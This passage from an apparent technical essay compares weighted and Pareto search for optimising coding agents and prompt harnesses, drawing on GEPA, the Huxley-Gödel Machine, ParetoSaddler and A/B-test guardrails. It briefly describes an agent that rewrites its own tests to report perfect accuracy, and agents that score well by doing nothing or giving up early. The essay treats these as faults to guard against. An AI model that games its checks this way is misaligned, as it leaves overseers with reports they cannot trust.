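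At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average. *GEPA in depth*, in the documentation for DSPy, a software library that includes GEPA, explains: "The frontier is for exploration; the aggregate is for selection." In a short run reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one prompt averaged 0.912 on the validation set and another 0.9185. The second was the final choice, but the first remained available as a parent because it did better on some tasks.

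An average over tasks is a fixed-weight score that gives every task the same weight. Always rewriting the candidate with the best average is therefore a weighted search, while GEPA runs a Pareto search and makes a weighted choice at the end. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two, keeping the rest of the program the same. They also tried beam search, which builds on the four best candidates instead of one. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA (answering questions from several documents), IFBench (following instructions), HoVer (checking claims) and PUPA (protecting private information).

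| How the search picks a parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (original prompts) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Always the best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Among the four best averages | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| From the front over tasks | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

Searching with a Pareto front improved scores by 12.44 points over the original prompts, about twice the 6.05 points gained by always choosing the best candidate. Keeping four candidates instead of one did not help, so the gain seems to depend on which candidates the search keeps rather than how many. In one example run, the search that always chose the best candidate found one improvement early and spent the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

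This comparison covers one small model, and GEPA does not do well everywhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to improve two agent harnesses on banking tasks and on tasks in a computer terminal. Average success changed by +0.8 and −0.8 percentage points on the banking tasks and by +2.7 and −1.8 on the terminal tasks. For comparison, a single agent's success rate typically varied by two to five points between passes through the tasks. They did not test a version of GEPA that always chose the best candidate, so their results do not contradict the table, but the results do suggest that choosing parents well is not enough to make a search succeed.

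GEPA's front also excludes a candidate that is cheap or fast but never has the best score on a task. A team could include speed and cost by scoring each task with a formula like SICA's, but the do-nothing agent would then become a problem again. On any task that no candidate has solved, stopping at once scores 0.5 and every real attempt scores less. The do-nothing agent would therefore stay on the front, and the search would often choose it as a parent if many tasks were unsolved. Gating the score on correctness prevents this, because any agent that solves at least one task then dominates the do-nothing agent.

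### Present scores and future descendants

GEPA keeps weaker candidates, assuming some will lead to better ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* tests how well an agent's current score predicts the quality of its descendants. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a similar self-improving coding agent, rely on current scores to choose which agent to modify next. After each search, the paper compared every agent's own score with the highest score among its descendants.

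The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.27 and 0.44 for these two systems on two sets of coding tasks. An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. Noise in the scores probably lowered these correlations.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine replaces the agent's own score with a pooled success rate for the agent and all its descendants so far. Suppose agent X passes 7 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent Y passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. X has the higher individual score, but the pooled rate is 19/50 = 38% for X and 35/50 = 70% for Y, so the search would build on Y more often. To test this estimate fairly, the researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The correlations were then 0.78 and 0.63 when agents with more test results counted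 for more, and 0.51 and 0.87 when all agents counted equally.

All three systems started from the same agent and were allowed 800 task attempts. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The gap between the two Gödel Machines is only two problems, and repeated errors stopped SICA's search after 360 attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests promising agents more often and drops poor ones early, so its better choice of parents may not explain the whole gain. Like GEPA, it uses one measure to guide the search and another, the agent's own test results, to choose the winner.

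Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by modifying existing agents, all with the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of their four pools. This is partly expected, because a high scorer has less room to improve and may owe part of its score to luck. A weaker agent can also improve more and still produce worse offspring. The result is therefore a reason to build on several agents, but not to avoid the best one.

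### When the weights should guide the search

Weighted search has an advantage when time or money is short. Chen and Li measured how much of the budget each method needed to match the best typical result of weighted search. On most configuration and release problems, weighted search reached that result sooner, although Pareto search usually overtook it if both kept running. On service composition, Pareto search often needed fewer candidates, but the results varied widely with the weights.

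The time and money needed for the extra search depend on what it takes to test each candidate. In release planning, a search could test 20,000 candidates in under seven seconds, so there was little reason to stop early. In configuration tuning, each test meant running real software, and budgets of 300 to 10,000 candidates took between 26 minutes and almost four hours. Coding agents are far more expensive to test. SICA's main run produced sixteen versions for about $7,000, or roughly $440 each, so even the study's smallest budget of 300 candidates would cost about $130,000. At that price, the two researchers' advice would be to search with the weights.

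GEPA is some evidence that a Pareto front can help even in small searches. In the PUPA run that Agrawal and colleagues describe in detail, the best prompt was only the eleventh new candidate the search stored. But GEPA's front covers dozens of tasks and so contains much more information than a front over three averages. The result therefore does not show that a front over speed, cost and quality would be equally useful.

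Pareto search also gained least when the weights were close to an extreme, such as 0.1 and 0.9. It searches along the whole front, and combining two very different candidates rarely produces one at either end. Users who care mostly about quality can have such weights. In the earlier example with a solution worth $100, SICA's limits led to weights of 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, close to the most uneven set in the study. Chen and Li recommend trial runs of both methods in such cases. They also expect the advantage of Pareto search to shrink with more than three components, because few candidates then dominate any other. Weighted search can also do better on simple problems with few local optima, and DSPy notes that always rewriting the best prompt gets results faster on simple tasks.

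A Pareto search over speed, cost and quality also keeps the do-nothing agent on the front throughout, because that agent is the cheapest and fastest of all. NSGA-II is even designed to preserve such extreme candidates. A search can exclude the do-nothing agent by requiring a low minimum quality, but a front does not correct bad weights. If the user's weighted sum ranks that agent first, using the sum to choose from the final front will select it.

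For a short and expensive run, a team can score candidates with its weights but also record quality, cost and time separately, which requires no extra tests. If progress stalls, it can then build on a different candidate from the Pareto front. Before SICA's last iteration, for example, its formula would have ranked iteration 12 highest as the parent, but iterations 10 and 14 were also on the front of average quality, cost and time. The team can also use the recorded figures to choose again if its prices change, although a search guided by the old prices may not have found the candidates that suit the new ones.

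## Keeping earlier gains across iterations

The fourth premise, that a search preserves its earlier gains if it evaluates every step by the weighted sum, holds for the sum but not necessarily for accuracy, which can fall at every step while the sum rises.

### Ten accepted steps

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its problems at $6 each, and the search that edits it scores each version with SICA's weights. Each edit lowers accuracy by two percentage points and saves 50 cents per problem, with no change in time. The lost accuracy lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and the saving raises it by 0.25 × 0.50/10 = 0.0125, so the search accepts each edit for a net gain of 0.0025.

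| Accepted edits | Accuracy | Cost per problem | Quality and cost terms of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $6.00 | 0.4500 |
| 1 | 68% | $5.50 | 0.4525 |
| 5 | 60% | $3.50 | 0.4625 |
| 10 | 50% | $1.00 | 0.4750 |

Keeping the version with the best score so far does not prevent this, because each new version scores higher than the last. Each step is also hard to notice, since two percentage points on a test of 50 problems is a single problem.

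Whether the user is worse off after the ten edits depends on how much a solution is worth to them. Over 100 problems, the edits save $500 and lose 20 solutions, so they pay off if a solution is worth less than $25. Under SICA's weights a solution is worth $20, which makes the user $100 better off, but someone who values a solution at $100 is $1,500 worse off. All eleven versions lie on a straight line, so the last is best at any value below $25 and the first is best at any value above it. A small error in the weights can therefore switch the search's choice between the first version and the last. For a user who needs at least 60% accuracy, a solution has no constant value, and the sixth edit takes the agent below that minimum.

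### What a Pareto archive keeps

None of the eleven versions dominates another, so a Pareto archive would keep them all, including the first. A search updates such an archive in four steps:

1. It measures the new candidate on every component.
2. If a stored candidate dominates the new one, it discards the new one and stops.
3. Otherwise, it removes every stored candidate that the new one dominates.
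4. It stores the new candidate.

Suppose the archive holds agents with 70% accuracy at $6, 60% at $3.50 and 50% at $1. A new agent with 58% at $4 does not enter the archive, because the 60% agent is more accurate and cheaper. An agent with 65% at $3 replaces the 60% agent. An agent with 55% at $2 joins without replacing anything.

*On Sequential Online Archiving of Objective Vectors* (López-Ibáñez, Knowles and Laumanns, 2011) explains that under this procedure, an archive with no size limit always holds the Pareto front of everything the search has tested. A measured trade-off leaves the archive only when one that dominates it takes its place, so neither the highest accuracy in the archive nor the highest weighted sum under any set of positive weights ever falls. A team that discovers its price of $20 was too low can go back to the 70% agent.

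The deployed candidate can still get worse when the team keeps an archive. If the team always deploys the archived agent with the highest score under SICA's weights, it deploys the same eleven versions in the same order, and accuracy still falls from 70% to 50%. To prevent this, the team needs a different rule for choosing from the archive, such as requiring at least 65% accuracy. A minimum accuracy also excludes the do-nothing agent, which is always on the front.

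An archive that compares agents by their average scores can also lose abilities on particular tasks. If a new agent solves ten problems that the old one failed, but fails eight that the old one solved, its average is higher. At the same cost and speed, it replaces the old agent, and the ability to solve those eight problems can be lost. A Pareto front over individual tasks, like GEPA's, keeps the old agent if no other candidate solves those eight.

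A faulty measurement can permanently remove good agents from the archive. An agent that rewrites its tests might measure 100% accuracy at a few cents per problem, and would then dominate and displace nearly every honest agent. Someone who later found the fault could restore the honest agents only if the search had saved them elsewhere. Storing every tested version, and using the Pareto front only to decide which ones to consider, is therefore safer.

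### Archives with a size limit

Many search programs limit the size of their archive, so they sometimes have to discard a candidate that nothing dominates. NSGA-II, one of the algorithms in Chen and Li's comparison, discards the candidate in the most crowded part of the front. This can make the archive worse. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) illustrates the problem with an archive that holds three candidates. The figures below are invented but follow the same pattern.

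| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | $1.00 |
| B | 80% | $0.50 |
| Do-nothing agent | 0% | $0 |
| D, arrives first | 50% | $0.30 |
| E, arrives second | 55% | $0.55 |

The archive starts with A, B and the do-nothing agent. NSGA-II always keeps the two ends of the front. It rescales each component to run from 0 to 1 and, for each candidate between the ends, adds up the gaps between the neighbours on either side. It then discards the candidate with the smallest sum. When D arrives, the sums are 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 for B and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for D, so the algorithm discards B. When E arrives, the sums are 1.2 for E and 1.1 for D, so it discards D. The archive now holds E instead of B. E is less accurate and more expensive than B, so it could enter only because the archive no longer contained B.

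In a test by López-Ibáñez and colleagues, an NSGA-II archive with 20 places was worse as a whole after 58 candidates than after 56. One rule that avoids this keeps the set of candidates that dominates the largest area of the chart. The set as a whole never gets worse, though a single member may be worse than one the archive dropped earlier. Another divides the chart into boxes and stores at most one candidate per box. It keeps only candidates that nothing tested so far dominates, but in one test it filled only one of the archive's ten places. No archive with a size limit can guarantee the best possible selection, because it has to discard some candidates before later ones arrive.

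A team that optimises coding agents can avoid the problem by not limiting how many old versions it keeps, since storing them costs almost nothing compared with testing them.

### More components, larger fronts

An archive gives less guidance as the number of components grows, because one candidate is less likely to dominate another. If the components are independent, the probability that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1/2 with two components, 1/4 with three and 1/8 with four.

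The expected size of the front for 100 random candidates follows from sorting them by quality, best first. With quality and cost as the only components, the candidate in position *i* is undominated only if it is the cheapest of the first *i*, which has a probability of 1/*i*. The expected number is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

With three components, the candidate in position *i* is kept if no earlier candidate beats it on both cost and time. This has probability (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*)/*i*, and adding the probabilities for all positions gives about 14 candidates. The same method gives about 28 for four components and 44 for five. A team that adds maintainability and review time to speed, cost and quality should therefore expect to keep almost half of its candidates, even if they are random.

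In practice, the components are correlated. Cost and time usually rise together, which makes the front smaller, but improving quality usually raises both, so the front grows.

### Noise in acceptance decisions

The strictest way to keep earlier gains is to reject any edit that makes a component worse. *JIT-Agent* (2026), which describes a model trained to write agent harnesses, uses a rule of this kind to choose some of its training examples. It ranks one harness above another only if the first earns a higher reward, is no worse on time or cost, and is better on at least one of those two. If measurements were exact, a search that followed this rule could not drift like the agent above.

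With noisy measurements, an edit that changes nothing is equally likely to look better or worse on each component. If the errors are independent, it has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, chance of passing on all three, so a search that tried 40 useless edits would accept about five. If cost and time always move together, the chance rises to one in four. *JIT-Agent* averages over repeated runs, which makes the errors smaller but no less likely to be favourable, so the chance of passing stays the same.

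The same rule also rejects useful edits. An edit that certainly improves quality but doesn't affect cost or time passes only one time in four, because both cost and time must appear no worse by luck.

Harmful edits can pass too. Suppose a test has 50 problems, and on one in ten of them, one version succeeds and the other fails. The measured difference in accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.1/50), or about 4.5 percentage points, so an edit that lowers true accuracy by two points will look no worse on accuracy about a third of the time.

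### ParetoSaddler's test for partial progress

Qian and colleagues designed ParetoSaddler, their method for improving agent harnesses, to judge edits under this kind of noise. When they ran the same harness six times on each of 20 tasks, the standard deviation for a single task averaged 19% of its mean in quality and 26% in cost. Each iteration of their method has four steps:

1. The system runs the parent harness three times on each of three training tasks.
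2. A language model reads the records of those runs and edits the harness.
3. The system runs the new harness on the same tasks, again three times each, and checks for credible progress in quality or cost.
4. If the new harness passes, the system tests it three times on every task in a larger development set and stores it as a possible parent.

The user's preference may influence which parent is used next, but no stored version is excluded because of it during the search. When the search ends, the user gets a harness selected according to that preference.

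The check in step 3 uses a Bayesian bootstrap, which estimates how far a result depends on which runs happened to occur. For the three runs of a task, the program draws three random weights that sum to 1 and uses them to recompute the average quality and cost. It does this 10,000 times for both harnesses. A draw counts in favour of the new harness if

ΔQ > 0, or ΔC < 0 and ΔQ ≥ −0.10

where ΔQ is the change in quality and ΔC the relative change in cost. The new harness moves on if at least 70% of the draws count in its favour. The general method can also limit the rise in cost when quality improves, but Qian and colleagues set no such limit. A harness may be cheap only because it gives up early, and fixing that fault makes it more expensive.

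One rejected edit shows how the check differs from a comparison of averages. The edit lowered cost by about 7% and average quality by 5.55 points, which is within the ten-point allowance. But nearly all the saving came from one task, where quality fell from 100% in every run to 13%, 67% and 87%. The other two tasks became more expensive. Only 55% of the draws supported the edit, so the system rejected it. In a later test on the development set, the edited harness scored 2.8 points lower and cost 10.7% more than its parent.

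The check is still lenient. If errors in quality and cost are independent and the ten-point limit never applies, a comparison of averages would pass a useless edit 75% of the time, and a 70% threshold lowers this only to about 66%. For a useless edit, the share of draws with no gain in quality and the share with no saving in cost behave roughly like two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The edit passes if their product is at most 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3 × (1 − ln 0.3). The true figure is probably a little higher, because the bootstrap understates the noise with only three runs per task. A false pass mostly wastes money, since the system still tests the harness on the larger set before it can be deployed.

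### Results on ClawMark and GAIA2

ClawMark tests agents on office work such as legal assistance and journalism, and GAIA2 tests them in simulated environments that change as the agents work. Both final tests used tasks from areas not used in the search. Qian and colleagues compared ParetoSaddler with two other methods. The version of AutoSaddler they used follows the same loop but optimises only quality. Meta-Harness tests every edit on all the training and development tasks, and its budget of task runs was 1.2 to 1.4 times ParetoSaddler's maximum.

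| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.86% | $1.17 | 56.22% | $0.78 |
| AutoSaddler, quality only | 73.86% | $1.24 | 57.33% | $0.61 |
| Meta-Harness, best quality on its front | 73.25% | $1.06 | 54.33% | $0.83 |
| Meta-Harness, minimum cost | 70.02% | $1.16 | 39.78% | $0.62 |
| ParetoSaddler, best quality on its front | 81.35% | $1.01 | 62.89% | $0.45 |
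| ParetoSaddler, lowest cost on its front | 79.60% | $0.92 | 62.11% | $0.47 |
| ParetoSaddler, minimum cost | 75.16% | $0.82 | 56.11% | $0.44 |

The two "minimum cost" searches looked for the cheapest harness with quality no more than ten points below the original's. The Meta-Harness and ParetoSaddler rows labelled "on its front" come from searches for a whole front. The researchers used development results to choose the two ends of each front. On GAIA2, the harness at the cheap end of ParetoSaddler's front was slightly more expensive in the final test than the one at the other end, so even the order of versions on a front can be partly due to noise.

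ParetoSaddler found better harnesses than the search that considered only quality. One likely reason is that a quality-only check must reject every edit to a harness that already solves all three training tasks, because its measured quality cannot rise. In one such case on GAIA2, an edit made the agent read short summaries of emails instead of full messages. Quality stayed at 100% and cost fell by 40%, so ParetoSaddler kept the edit. The new harness also had higher quality than its parent on the development set (55.9% compared with 54.4%).

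The archive also preserved gains that the newest version lacked. On ClawMark, an earlier version dominated the last of the 17 edits, and on GAIA2, earlier versions dominated the last two of 25, so returning the newest harness would have given a worse result on both benchmarks.

The GAIA2 result is stronger than the ClawMark result because it rests on 300 test tasks rather than 22, and a second search on GAIA2 reached 61.4% to 62.2% at $0.44 to $0.46. The search was expensive. On GAIA2, the language model that wrote the edits cost about $240, and the search could use up to 5,520 task runs, which would cost another $3,300 at 60 cents each. With a saving of 33 cents per task, it would take about 11,000 tasks to repay the total.

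### Which parts of ParetoSaddler helped

To test the parts of the method, Qian and colleagues repeated the ClawMark search with one part changed at a time.

| Search | Best quality on the front | Lowest cost on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.35% at $1.01 | 79.60% at $0.92 |
| One run per task | 75.71% at $0.97 | 76.95% at $0.95 |
| Averages instead of the bootstrap | 76.53% at $1.15 | 76.86% at $1.09 |

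Both changes gave worse results, but each comparison used one search per setting and 22 test tasks. The full method also had about three times as many runs to learn from as the single-run version. When the researchers applied both checks to the same 17 edits, 12 passed the bootstrap check and 14 passed the check on averages, so the large gap in the table may partly reflect how differently two searches can develop.

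In the minimum-cost setting, they also replaced the check that accepted progress in either component with one that required lower cost. Only three edits passed the stricter check, instead of eleven, and the resulting harness was worse. The stricter check would have rejected the eleventh edit, which raised quality on the training tasks from 83.65% to 87.62% but increased cost by 10.5%. Later edits built on that version and reduced its cost.

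This supports keeping versions that look too expensive, but it is not evidence against weighted sums, because a weighted sum would have accepted the edit too. At SICA's rate of 20 cents per point, the gain in quality was worth about 79 cents per task, while the extra cost was probably nearer 10 cents on a benchmark where tasks cost around a dollar. Qian and colleagues did not test a weighted search, so the size of ParetoSaddler's advantage over one is unknown.

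### Guardrail metrics

Companies that test changes to websites and apps face the same problem as these searches. They show a change to a random group of users and compare many measurements with those of a group that did not get it. Some combine the measurements into an "overall evaluation criterion", often a weighted sum. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, observe that such a criterion usually leaves out some of the things that should not get worse. They describe the rule at Spotify, the music-streaming company where they work, which releases a change only if it meets four conditions:

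- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
- No metric gets significantly worse.
- Checks on the experiment itself find no fault.

A guardrail metric is one that the team is not trying to improve but will not allow to fall by more than a set margin. A non-inferiority test asks for evidence that the true loss is smaller than that margin. With a margin of ε, a measured difference d and a standard error SE, a change passes at the usual 5% level if

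d − 1.645 × SE > −ε

A non-inferiority test is stricter than checking that nothing got significantly worse. A small experiment rarely finds a significant loss, so almost any change passes that check, whereas noise makes a change less likely to pass a non-inferiority test. In the earlier example with 50 problems and a standard error of 4.5 points, a version that scores the same as its predecessor could still be 7.4 points worse, so it fails a test with a two-point margin.

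A useful guardrail therefore needs many more tasks than most agent searches use. The test would need about 1,550 problems to give an unchanged agent an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin. With 50 problems, the margin would have to be at least about 11 points to give the same chance.

Adding guardrails makes it more likely that a good change is rejected, but not that a harmful one is accepted. A change that truly breaches a guardrail's margin can be accepted only if it passes that guardrail's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other guardrails there are. Extra guardrails therefore do not require stricter tests. But a good change has to pass every test, and Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten do is below 11%.

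Their remedy is to make each test more sensitive. To keep the overall risk of rejecting a good change below β with G guardrails, each test should have at most a β/(G + 1) chance of rejecting it. If accuracy is the success metric, cost and time are the guardrails, and β is 20%, each test needs a 93.3% chance of passing a good change instead of 80%, which takes about 1.6 times as many observations.

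Each success metric, by contrast, gives a useless change another chance to succeed by luck. Teams usually compensate by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of metrics. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that they should count only the success metrics. A team with two success metrics and ten guardrails would then test each success metric at the 2.5% level, instead of about 0.4% if it also counted the guardrails.

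A search could use the same rule with a weighted sum as its success metric and accuracy as a guardrail. An edit would still have to improve the sum to count as progress, but a cost saving could no longer offset a large loss of accuracy in a single step.

### Margins that add up

A margin limits the loss at each step, not the total. In the drift example, each of the ten edits loses two points of accuracy. If the search measured accuracy exactly and compared each version with its parent, all ten edits would pass a guardrail with a three-point margin.

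Medical researchers call this "biocreep". Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example in which the newest treatment is 40% less effective than the original after four successive trials. It also explains that patients who switch treatments during a trial make the two groups look more alike, which makes an inferior treatment more likely to pass. A benchmark on which both versions solve nearly every problem could similarly hide a loss.

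Wide margins make the problem worse, but researchers are tempted to use them because narrow margins need large trials. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators ask researchers to calculate two margins and use the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the established treatment's effect, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would accept. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the original treatment's results against a placebo, not only on its result in a later comparison.

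For an agent search, the equivalent is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version. With a three-point margin and exact measurements, the drifting agent would stop at 68%, because the second edit would take it four points below the start. ParetoSaddler's minimum-cost search uses the original harness as its reference. But a fixed reference does not protect later gains. If an agent has improved from 50% to 70%, a margin of three points below the original still allows it to fall to 47%.

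The reference should therefore move up when a better version appears, and never down. Choosing the version with the highest recorded accuracy would set the standard too high, since part of that score is probably luck. The search can correct for this by rerunning the reference on the same fresh tasks as each new candidate. Even then, each test lets through up to 5% of the edits that breach the margin, so a search that proposes a hundred such edits could accept about five. A final comparison with the reference on tasks the search has never used would catch most of the resulting loss, if the team has kept the earlier versions.
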